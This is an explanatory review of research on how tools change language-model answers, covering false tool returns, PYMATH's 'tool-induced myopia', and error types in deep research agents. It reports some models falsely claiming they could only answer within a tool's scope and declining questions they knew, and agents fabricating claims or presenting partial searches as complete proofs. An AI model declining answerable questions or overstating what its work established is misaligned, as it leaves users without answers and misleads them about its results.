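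Training also helped little. Yang and colleagues gave three models preference training in which the better response resisted the false return. Adoption of false returns fell in all three, but by less than five points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on successful runs with correct returns raised its adoption rate by about 12 points and lowered its accuracy with correct returns by 11. Each method used only a few hundred examples or questions, so larger training runs might do better.

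The models seem to contain the information needed to reject a false return. A simple classifier that read their activations could tell false calculations they had adopted from correct ones they had accepted almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction associated with false returns, hoping to make the models more likely to reject them. On 100 problems, a small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false returns from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false returns from 23% to 29%. A large shift left it with 10% accuracy even when the interpreter returned correct results.

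A separate program can catch some errors in the model's own code before they reach the answer. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, an agent with a program that records facts about each data table and checks new operations against them. The program rejects a merge of two rankings that doesn't specify how to pair the rows, and a search for "United States" in a column if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". On the 1,054 tasks, RADAR delivered 289 wrong results that looked normal, compared with DS-STAR's 405. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, probably because that choice often depends on what the user meant.

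### Ignoring a correct result

Xu and colleagues found the opposite problem in models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. They had a separate language model check more than 32,000 solutions for conflicts between the reasoning and the output of the code. Such conflicts appeared in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, and in more than half of the conflicts the model being checked stuck to its own reasoning. In a closer analysis of four models on four problem sets, ignoring a correct result caused at least 15% of each model's errors on each set.

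Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has just written. Their method takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in the program and combines these probabilities in a geometric mean. For a program of $n$ tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the confidence is

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

If $C$ is at least 0.96, the software inserts an instruction into the model's reasoning to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to improve the code or reconsider the approach. The software thus treats high confidence in the code as evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. Xu and colleagues found support for this assumption, since another model trained to grade reasoning gave higher scores to the reasoning that came before high-confidence code.

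This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight versions of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The choice of threshold mattered little between 0.93 and 0.98. Accuracy fell when the threshold was much lower, because the models accepted nearly everything, or much higher, because they accepted almost nothing. The largest gain, 7.5 points for ReTool-32B, came mostly from two small sets of competition problems, so it is less certain than the general improvement. Some of the improvement may come from the extra prompt to reconsider, which can help even when the model hasn't ignored anything.

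The threshold can miss a very uncertain choice in a long program. Xu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because improbable tokens pull it down, but one has little effect among many probable ones. Suppose a program has 50 tokens, and the model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.99 at every position except the one where it chooses which census figure to divide by. There, the probability is only 0.30. The confidence is then about 0.967, which is above the threshold, so the software instructs the model to trust the result.

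### Why both findings can be true

The models Yang and colleagues tested adopted false tool returns too readily, while those Xu and colleagues tested often ignored true ones. Both findings can hold for a single model because the two rates have different denominators. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model adopted a false return in runs where it saw one, and Xu and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers in which the model had ignored a return.

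Suppose a model uses code on 1,000 problems, and the code returns a correct result for 900 of them and a false one for 100. The model accepts 80 of the false results, ignores 36 of the correct ones, and makes no other errors. Its adoption rate for false results is 80%, and it ignores only 4% of correct results. Ignoring correct results still causes 31% of its errors (36 of 116), because correct results are nine times as common as false ones.

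The tasks also differ. In Yang and colleagues' code test, the tool's output was the whole answer to a one-line calculation. With a working interpreter, six of the models got 99.8% right, so they rarely ignored correct results. In a competition problem, the code may rest on a mistaken assumption, as when the model in Cheng and colleagues' example counted 75 arrangements instead of 88. Questioning the code therefore makes sense on such problems, but a model that does so will sometimes reject a correct result.

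Differences in the instructions probably widened the gap. Yang and colleagues told the models to use the interpreter. Xu and colleagues told two of the models they tested that the code's output was "only auxiliary" and that the models could choose whether to believe it.

### How many false returns a model can afford

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Let $k$ be the share of questions the model answers correctly without the tool, and $e$ the share of returns that are false. Let $v$ be the override rate, and $u$ the uptake, or how often the model accepts a true return on a question it would otherwise get wrong.

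The tool corrects an answer when the model doesn't know it, the return is true and the model accepts it. It spoils an answer when the model knows it, the return is false and the model accepts that. The tool therefore pays when

$$(1-k)(1-e)\,u > k\,e\,v$$

Solving for $e$ gives the share of false returns at which gains and losses are equal:

$$e^* = \frac{(1-k)\,u}{(1-k)\,u + k\,v}$$

The values of $k$ and $v$ are Yang and colleagues' averages. The value of $u$ is a rough estimate from Varlamov and colleagues, who tested what small models knew without tool returns, then gave them factual questions with correct or incorrect returns. Four models followed a correct return on 86.0% to 93.1% of the questions they had got wrong alone, so 0.9 is a reasonable assumption for $u$. The table also shows how many answers out of 1,000 the tool would correct and how many it would spoil if 10% of its returns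 were false.

| Case | $k$ | $v$ | Corrected | Spoiled | Break-even $e^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, average | 0.547 | 0.564 | 367 | 31 | 0.57 |
| Code, average | 0.853 | 0.335 | 119 | 29 | 0.32 |
| Code, Muse Glimmer | 0.930 | 0.047 | 57 | 4 | 0.59 |
| Code, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.931 | 0.491 | 56 | 46 | 0.12 |

Search would make the average model less accurate only if more than half of its returns were false, but code would do so once about a third were false. The model overrode its own answers less often with code than with search, so the difference comes from how many questions it could already answer correctly without the tool. The more it can answer correctly by itself, the fewer false returns it takes to make it less accurate, because it has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. If a model could do 99% of the calculations itself and had the average override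 rate, code would make it less accurate once about 3% of returns were false.

A low override rate can compensate for this. Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4-mini are about equally good at arithmetic without a tool, but Muse can tolerate about five times as many false returns. A model can't analyse a large data file without a tool, so $k$ is close to zero and an interpreter helps even if the model's code is often faulty.

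The formula assumes that false returns are equally common on questions the model knows and on those it doesn't. They may be concentrated on obscure or disputed questions, in which case the formula would need two values of $e$. It also assumes that the model calls the tool every time. A model that searched only when it didn't know the answer would avoid most of the spoiled answers. Yang and colleagues measured $v$ with search results that all supported the same wrong answer, so $v$ would probably be lower where sources disagree.

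In this calculation, a false return adds no error when the model doesn't know the answer, since it would have been wrong anyway. But without the tool the model might have said that it didn't know, and with a source to cite it may state the wrong answer more confidently. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong film title.

Reducing $v$ is worthwhile only if $u$ doesn't fall too much as a result. Varlamov and colleagues trained the same small models to resist false returns. After training, Mistral-7B kept its correct answer against a false return in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%. But it followed correct returns on only 57.9% of the questions it got wrong alone, down from 86.0%. If the model knows half of the answers, the trained version does better by the formula only when more than about 40% of returns are false. Llama-3.1-8B did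 better with the same training, keeping its correct answer in 31.6% of cases, up from 17.1%, and following correct returns almost as often as before.

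## How having a tool changes reasoning and answers

The break-even formula in the previous section includes only the harm from false returns. A model can also do worse with a tool that always returns correct results, because it may reason differently when the tool is available. Having a tool available changes some models' answers even when they never call it.

### A search in place of a proof

In one competition problem, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a Python interpreter, first found the set from 6 to 11 by hand, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script to try every pairing for each starting number up to some limit. The script found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. The model answered with all three sets because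 the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

The answer is correct, and the script worked. But there are infinitely many starting numbers, so a search that stops somewhere can't rule out another set further on. Closing the gap takes two lines. If the smallest number is $n$, no pair has a product above $(n+4)(n+5)$, and two pairs' products add up to at least $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$. A solution therefore requires

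$$n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) \le (n+4)(n+5)$$

This simplifies to $n^2 - 3n - 18 \le 0$, which holds only up to $n = 6$, so checking six starting numbers is enough. The model had already written $n^2 - 3n - 18 = 0$ while working by hand, but it didn't use the equation to bound $n$.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) uses the term "tool-induced myopia" for cases where having a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute, so a correct answer lacks a justification. The model may test cases instead of proving a claim, skip a derivation, or stop once the code returns a plausible number. The term applies only when the model calls the tool correctly and the code runs without errors. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the derivation.

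### How PYMATH measures reasoning

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems chosen as ones that Python helps with but can't solve alone. GPT-5 judged whether code would help with problems from four existing collections and whether code alone would solve them. Two of the researchers checked 40 of these judgements. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems for which it had marked code as helpful but not sufficient, so perhaps a quarter of PYMATH doesn't fit the description. The researchers used 1,000 problems for testing and the rest for training.

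The researchers compared each model with and without Python on four measures. Accuracy, the share of correct final answers, can't reveal myopia because a myopic solution may still have the right answer. They calculated the other three measures only for solutions with correct answers.

For the win rate, GPT-5 received a model's two solutions to the same problem in random order and graded each for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. The solution with fewer errors won, though it may still be incomplete.

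The miss rate is the fraction of a reference solution's steps that are missing from the model's solution. It can reveal a skipped derivation, but it also penalises a model that uses a different valid method.

A small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics produced the step score by judging each step. It can give a high score to a solution that omits the crucial step but whose written steps are all valid.

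According to Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, myopia shows up as accuracy that stays level or rises with the tool while the win rate and step score fall and the miss rate rises. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without Python, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
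| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
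| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

### How strong is the evidence for myopia?

The averages fit the expected pattern, but only three of the seven models fit it fully: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1-mini also fits if its small drop in accuracy is noise. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini won more comparisons with the tool than without it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got a higher step score with the tool.

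On average, models without Python won 52.4% of comparisons, but the paper's abstract makes the effect look larger. It reports that tools raise accuracy by up to 19.3 points, while models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". The 41.5% is a relative difference. GPT-4.1-mini won 58.6% of comparisons without the tool and 41.4% with it, a difference of 17.2 points. The abstract's two figures also come from different models. The 19.3-point gain was for o4-mini, which also did slightly better in the comparisons with the tool, whereas GPT-4.1-mini became less accurate with it.

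Without a tool, the miss rate was already 46.2% in solutions that reached the right answer. Many of the missing steps are probably absent because the model took another valid route or wrote less detail than the reference. The tool raised the miss rate by 2.6 points, and some of that increase may also come from different routes, since having an interpreter makes some methods more attractive.

The choice of problems could also have produced part of the effect. If the miss rate and step score cover every problem that each version solved, the version with Python is graded on harder problems, because it solved more of the hard ones. Comparing only the problems that both versions solved would avoid this. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose by 12.5 points, and its step score fell the most. Its solutions also included remarks about debugging code, which a grader of mathematical steps might mark down.

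GPT-5 was one of the models tested, and it also selected the problems, judged the comparisons and counted the missing steps. Any bias in its view of what a good solution looks like would therefore affect several measures at once. The step scorer doesn't share this bias, but it seems unreliable for comparing models because it gave the lowest scores to GPT-5, the most accurate model in the test.

People also read ten solutions from each model. The researchers chose those with the highest miss rates among solutions that had correct answers but had lost the comparison and contained steps marked as wrong. Myopia appeared in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the behaviour exists, but the percentage isn't an estimate of how common it is, because the researchers picked the most suspicious cases.

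### From arithmetic to assumptions

With Python, the models made fewer arithmetic and algebra errors, but nearly all of them made more errors in logic, assumptions and strategy. The share of solutions without any error also fell. Yao and colleagues found a similar shift with Wikipedia, which reduced invented facts but increased faulty reasoning. However, all the PYMATH solutions graded here had the right answer.

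*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in questions about photographs, such as how many bottles are in a pack with "24" printed on it. Letting models write code raised their accuracy, and the gain was 2.48 to 7.17 points larger when the question included a hint about what to count. Code seems to have helped the models more with counting than with choosing what to count.

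Myopia also appeared to get worse as models made more tool calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by number of calls, from 0–3 to 12 or more. For most models, solutions with more calls lost more often to the text-only version, missed more steps and got lower step scores. The trend sometimes reversed in the highest group, which contained few solutions.

The length and complexity of the code didn't explain this trend, but the difficulty of the problems might. On a hard problem, a model is likely to need more calls and is also more likely to leave gaps in its argument. Researchers could test whether the calls themselves do harm by giving the same model the same problems with different limits on the number of calls. Claude Opus 4 also fits the trend poorly. It used Python on 99.8% of problems, more than any other model, yet had the best win rate with the tool.

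### When a missing proof is an error

A correct answer without a proof may be all the user needs, for example if they only have to enter a number in an answer box. But a user who wants to learn the method or build on the result also needs the proof.

A search can also be a proof. If a problem has finitely many cases and a program tests them all, the proof is complete, though it may still need to explain why there are no other cases. In Lin and Xu's polygon problem, for example, the program tested all 10,000 possible pairs. A search can also prove that something exists by finding it.

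Another PYMATH problem requires both an example and a proof that nothing better exists. A "lame king" moves like a chess king but can't move within its column. The task is to find the most cells it can visit without repeating one, starting in a corner of a 7 × 7 board. o4-mini correctly answered 43. If a program finds a path through 43 cells, anyone can check it, which settles that half of the answer. But the model also had to show that 44 is impossible, and it mentioned a "sharper" counting argument for this without giving it.

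Every move takes the king from an odd-numbered column to an even-numbered one or back. The even columns contain 21 cells, and the king starts in an odd column, so it can visit at most 22 cells in odd columns and 43 in total. o4-mini had noted that every move changes the column but did not derive this limit.

A search up to an arbitrary limit cannot prove a claim about all numbers. The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A model that tried the first 30 values and concluded that the formula always gives primes would be wrong.

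Leaving out the proof is therefore an error if the user asked for one, or if the model presents a result as established when its search couldn't establish it. Gemini's phrase "strongly suggests" accurately described its evidence, but it then wrote "Therefore, the sets are" and listed them as a complete answer. If it had said that it found three sets and searched only up to a certain number, the user could have decided whether to look further.

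### Teaching a model to give the derivation

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and derive the solution mathematically. The second was preference training on pairs of solutions with the same correct answer, so the model couldn't learn to prefer the better solution just because its answer was right. GPT-4.1 wrote the better solution under the first remedy's instruction, then produced the worse one by rewriting parts of the better one so that they relied on the code's output and skipped some of the mathematics.

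| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate against the ordinary Python version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| With Python | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| With Python and the instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| With Python after preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The instruction made the model win slightly more than half of its comparisons but removed most of the accuracy it had gained from Python. Preference training instead raised accuracy by 0.6 points. That is six problems in 1,000 and could be chance, but the miss rate fell below that of the model without Python. The model therefore seems to have written out more of the derivation, not just learned to avoid phrases like "the computation suggests".

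However, both remedies lowered the step score, which was supposed to rise as myopia decreased. Either the extra steps contain more mistakes, or the scorer doesn't measure this kind of improvement well. People would have to read a sample of the solutions to find out which.

### Questions that models stop answering

Having a tool can also change a model's answer even when the model doesn't call it. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten fields, with one tool per field. In each pair, one question needs the tool, and the other is on the same subject but is easy and doesn't need it. With a weather tool, for instance, a model might have to report the current weather in Paris or name the layer of the atmosphere that contains most weather.

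Six models answered the easy questions with no tool, then answered the same questions with the unnecessary tool available. The models received no instruction to use or avoid the tool. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% overall. The last column in the table shows the effect of an added instruction.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
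|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Tool calls could account for less than 8 of the 76 points Flash-Lite lost, even if every call had led to a wrong answer. On one question, it correctly named the anemometer when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available it said it could only provide weather information. That description of itself was false, since it knew the answer. Llama, however, called the tool on three quarters of the questions, and those calls could account for most of its wrong answers.

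Paturi and colleagues think the affected models treat the tool as a limit on what they may answer. Two findings support this. The drop tended to be largest when the tool's purpose was closest to the question, as when a tool for definite integrals accompanied a question about an indefinite one. And a four-sentence instruction containing the words "availability does not limit your general knowledge", in reference to tools, raised the overall rate to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

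The models may have learned this habit from training meant to stop tool hallucination. If developers train a model on impossible requests like those in Yin and colleagues' test, it could learn to decline whenever its tool doesn't fit the question, even if it knows the answer. Nobody tested this explanation here, and it would have to explain why Grok and GPT-OSS were hardly affected.

The instruction made some models do worse on the questions that did need a tool. GPT-OSS called the tool in 72.4% of cases instead of 94.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama's correct answers rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, so the instruction doesn't always reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

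A successful tool call earlier in the conversation changed many answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. When the tool became available, the models got 1,056 questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. After the earlier call, they answered 410 of these correctly again, but got another 232 wrong that they had answered correctly both with and without the tool available. A model's total number of correct answers can therefore stay almost the same while many of its individual answers change.

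The size of the drop may not be typical of current systems. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had only one narrow tool and answered each question once per condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, also graded the answers. But the questions had short, definite answers, so it is unlikely to have marked three quarters of Flash-Lite's correct replies wrong. The grades record only whether an answer was correct, so they don't show how many failures were refusals.

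### Easy calculations with a calculator

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found smaller losses on school mathematics problems that models could mostly solve without tools. With tools available, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0%, although it made only about one tool call per ten questions. Gemini 3's fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. Tools raised most models' accuracy on the problems that each model usually got wrong without them.

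Part of this contrast comes from how the problems were sorted. A problem counted as easy for a model if the model got it right in at least half of eight attempts without tools. Some problems will have passed that test by luck, and the model would have done worse on them in a second round even without a tool. The same effect exaggerates how much tools helped on the hard problems. It can't easily explain Gemini's loss of 11.5 points, since a model that averages 98% can owe little of its score to luck.

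Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to find which part of tool use causes errors. They gave GPT-4.1-mini school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. It solved 90.7% by ordinary reasoning and 86.8% when it had to write in the format of tool calls but had no tool. With a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, it solved 48.8%. A working calculator raised this to 76.6%, which was still lower than either score without a calculator.

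The low score with the dummy overstates how much making calls reduces accuracy, because a model that relies on a calculator for arithmetic needs the results. Comparing the working calculator with ordinary reasoning is more informative. On the original problems, without the irrelevant sentences, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy still fell from 93.2% with ordinary reasoning to 75.4% with the calculator. In about half of its failures with the calculator, it hadn't completed enough calculations to solve the problem. It seems to have stopped too early, even though it could carry out all the steps when it reasoned in text. The two other models tested, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, lost even more accuracy.

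### Shorter reasoning about images

Even when tools raise a model's overall accuracy, it may get some questions wrong that it got right without them. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReVision*, asked a large Qwen3.5 model 11,572 questions about images, first without tools and then with web search and Python. The questions came from six test sets, which included Earth science and school examination questions. Tools raised average accuracy on all six, from 57.8% to 60.1% overall. But the model got 9.7% of the questions right without tools and wrong with them, so its answers to about 12% must have changed from wrong to right.

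One question about a map of old mines required understanding longwall mining, which removes a seam along one long face. Without tools, the model connected the method with a large area labelled "Ironstone mined" and answered correctly. With tools, it searched five times and reasoned that fireclay occurs with coal and that miners commonly extract coal by longwall. Both statements are generally true, but relying on them instead of the map led the model to the wrong answer.

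The tools did not cause all of the 9.7%, since some answers would change if the model were run twice on the same questions. On WorldVQA, the set with the smallest gain, 7.3% of questions went from right to wrong while accuracy stayed at 36.3%, so about as many went from wrong to right. Chance alone could produce this pattern. Running the model twice without tools and counting the changed answers would show how much of the 9.7% is due to chance.

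A smaller Qwen3.5 model lost more correct answers than it gained when it ran in a harness, a program that manages a model's tools and memory. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, tested it on 198 difficult science questions in three harnesses. In each harness, the model solved 8 to 13 questions that it had missed alone, but missed 18 to 36 that it had got right alone. With one attempt per question, some of these changes are due to chance. *AlphaDiana* also reports a test of another model, Kimi-K2.6, in one harness with and without the tool descriptions, using 30 competition problems and four attempts at each. Without the descriptions, correct attempts rose from 104 to 116 out of 120, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from 30 to 29.

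The Qwen model that answered the image questions also reasoned less with tools on five of the six sets. Its total reasoning per question fell by 31.3% to 65.2% on those five and rose by 8.6% on the other. The reasoning in each turn was 60.5% to 89.8% shorter, but the total is a better measure because some shortening per turn is inevitable when a model divides its reasoning between several calls.

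Some of Pan and colleagues' results count against the idea that the model gets questions wrong because it thinks less, and they don't claim that it does. Instructing the model to think more lowered its accuracy on WorldVQA from 36.3% to 30.7%. Their remedy lets the model choose at any point to look at the image again with all other tools switched off. This raised accuracy above ordinary tool use on all six sets, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. When they gave Kimi-K2.5 the same option, its accuracy rose on all three sets they tried, while its reasoning became even shorter.

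Looking at the image again may explain only part of the improvement. On VisualSimpleQA, a set of factual questions about images, a dummy version of the action that returned only a placeholder still produced 5.5 of the 7.5 points gained. To use the dummy, the model still had to write down what it knew, what it was unsure of and what it planned to do next. On WorldVQA, the dummy produced only 1.4 of the 4.6 points gained, so most of the improvement there came from looking at the image again.

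## Errors that build up over a long search

The question about the town's growth took one search and one calculation. A deep research agent, which searches the web over many steps and then writes a long report with citations, may make dozens of tool calls. Suppose the user wants a report on why the town grew. Early on, the model writes in its notes that most new residents came from nearby villages, although nothing it has read supports this. It then searches for why people left the villages, finds that two village schools closed, and reports that the closures drove the town's growth. The cited page confirms that the schools closed, but the model made its mistake several steps earlier, when it wrote the unsupported note that determined what it searched for.

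Retrieved text also piles up during a long run, so a page with the real migration figures may be in the model's context without affecting the report. What the model found is mixed in the report with what it inferred, often in the same confident tone.

### How a small error rate compounds

As in a long calculation, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$, provided its errors are independent and it never corrects one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

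$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

The last column of the table uses $s = 0.5$.

| Accuracy per step | No error in 10 steps | No error in 40 steps | Steps until half the runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 14 |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 35 |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 82% | 139 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps a model can manage in a run.

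Checking can have the same effect. Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of its steps, and a check catches three quarters of the errors before the next step builds on them. Only 0.5% of steps then pass on an error, and the share of 40-step runs in which no error is passed on rises from 45% to 82%. A later check also helps, but more work is wasted. If the model looks for support for its note about the villages just before writing the report, it can still drop the explanation, but it has already run the searches about schools for nothing.

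A catch rate of three quarters is plausible. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems made claims about how closely existing papers matched a new research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims. When the systems checked the claims themselves, they rejected 21 of those 26, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, and a check that discards a quarter of the correct claims also lengthens the search.

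### Errors that cause more errors

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a run. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had the plan and all the facts, so they could only fail at carrying out the steps. Without written reasoning, nearly all of them got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

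The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, this is causal evidence that mistakes in the context produce further mistakes. The planted errors affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

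This is only partly reassuring for research agents. The test counts a step as correct if the model adds correctly to its previous total, even when that total is wrong. By that standard, a competent search for reasons to leave the villages would also count as correct. Reasoning may keep a model from becoming less accurate after a mistake, but it doesn't remove a false premise from the model's notes.

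Accuracy per step also depends on how hard the step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written counter where Sinha and colleagues' running total failed, because the counter only went up by one each time. A research run mixes easy steps with hard ones, so no single value of $p$ describes it.

### Four types of error in a research run

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for errors throughout the runs of six research agents. They describe a run as a loop in which the model plans its next actions, a search engine returns documents, and the model summarizes what it has learned before planning again. The final report counts as the last summary. They treat the search engine as an outside source and count only the model's errors, so they don't count it as an error when a summary faithfully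 repeats a false web page.

A grounding error is a claim that the sources don't support. Zhan and colleagues call it fabricated if nothing in the recorded run supports it, and misattributed if the cited documents don't support it but another retrieved document does. With $C$ for the set of all claims, the rate is

$$H_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabricated}}| + |C_{\text{misattributed}}|}{|C|}$$

An intent error occurs when the model's plan departs from what the user asked. The model may take an action that misreads the request, or it may ignore a requirement, such as "full-time" in a search for jobs. With $A$ for the actions and $Q$ for the separate requirements in the request, the score adds two shares:

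$$H_I = \frac{|A_{\text{deviating}}|}{|A|} + \frac{|Q_{\text{ignored}}|}{|Q|}$$

A propagation error is an action that makes sense only if an earlier unsupported claim is true, like the search for reasons to leave the villages. Its rate is the share of such actions:

$$H_P = \frac{|A_{\text{propagated}}|}{|A|}$$

Noise-induced error means that the model retrieved relevant evidence and didn't use it. To measure this, a program sorts the retrieved passages into groups on the same subject and ranks the groups by relevance to the request. Each ignored group $c$ adds a penalty that depends on its size $S_c$, its rank $R_c$ and the number $N_c$ of lower-ranked groups that the model did use. The score divides the total by roughly the largest penalty possible:

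$$H_N = \frac{1}{P_{\text{worst}}} \sum_{c\ \text{ignored}} \frac{S_c N_c}{R_c}$$

Suppose the search about the town returns four groups, from most to least relevant: migration (three passages), births (two), housing (one) and local history (one). If the report uses only migration and local history, the penalties are $2 \times 1 / 2$ for births and $1 \times 1 / 3$ for housing, or about 1.33 in total. Using only the two least relevant groups would have given a penalty of 8, so the score is $1.33 / 8$, or about 0.17. This differs from the share of evidence ignored, which is three of the seven passages.

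### How the claims are split and checked

A language model first splits each run into its smallest parts, turning the request into requirements, the plans into actions, and the summaries and report into claims. For example, it splits "The town grew by 7.5% and gained a railway station" into two claims. Its instructions are to leave out statements containing words like "may" or "likely", so an agent isn't penalized for labelling an inference as an inference.

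The program compares each claim in the report with the documents cited for it, and each claim in the working notes with everything the run had retrieved. It selects the five most relevant passages, each 15 sentences long. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another handles the clearest cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 handles the rest. If the cited documents don't support a claim, the program searches the other retrieved documents to distinguish misattribution from fabrication. An unsupported claim in the notes can still be accepted if it follows reasonably from earlier supported claims.

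The label "fabricated" is too harsh for what the test measures. It covers even true facts that the model remembered from training if no retrieved document contains them. The recorded runs may also be incomplete, because Zhan and colleagues rebuilt most of them from what each company's website displayed.

The checker was right in 95.2% of cases on one public set of fact-checking questions and 87.3% on another, which covers scientific claims. Its error rate on scientific claims is about as large as the fabrication rates it was built to measure. Two people also reviewed 20 runs, with about 8,800 parts, and found discrepancies in 71% of the parts they reviewed in the first round. After three rounds of corrections to the checker's instructions, 4% remained. They seem to have used the same 20 runs each time, so new runs would probably contain more discrepancies.

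### Six systems on queries chosen to provoke errors

The resulting test, DeepHalluBench, has 100 queries. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 queries from three existing benchmarks and kept the 25 from each benchmark with the highest average error scores, 75 in total. They made the remaining 25 by changing a detail in an answerable question, such as a date, so that it had no answer, and spent about half an hour checking each one.

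The results are rates under stress, so they don't show how often these systems make errors on typical requests. The ignored-evidence column gives the score $H_N$, and the other columns give percentages of claims, requirements or actions.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Ignored evidence | Deviating actions | Ignored requirements | Propagated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
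| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen each fabricate or misattribute about 22% or 23% of their claims. They differ mainly in how much of each error they make. OpenAI's agent misattributes least but fabricates more than most, so ranking the agents by only one type of error would be misleading.

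Salesforce's system scores low for ignored evidence, probably because it searches less and so finds less evidence to ignore. It also misses more of the user's requirements than any other system. Zhan and colleagues couldn't score Grok's actions because its website doesn't show its plans.

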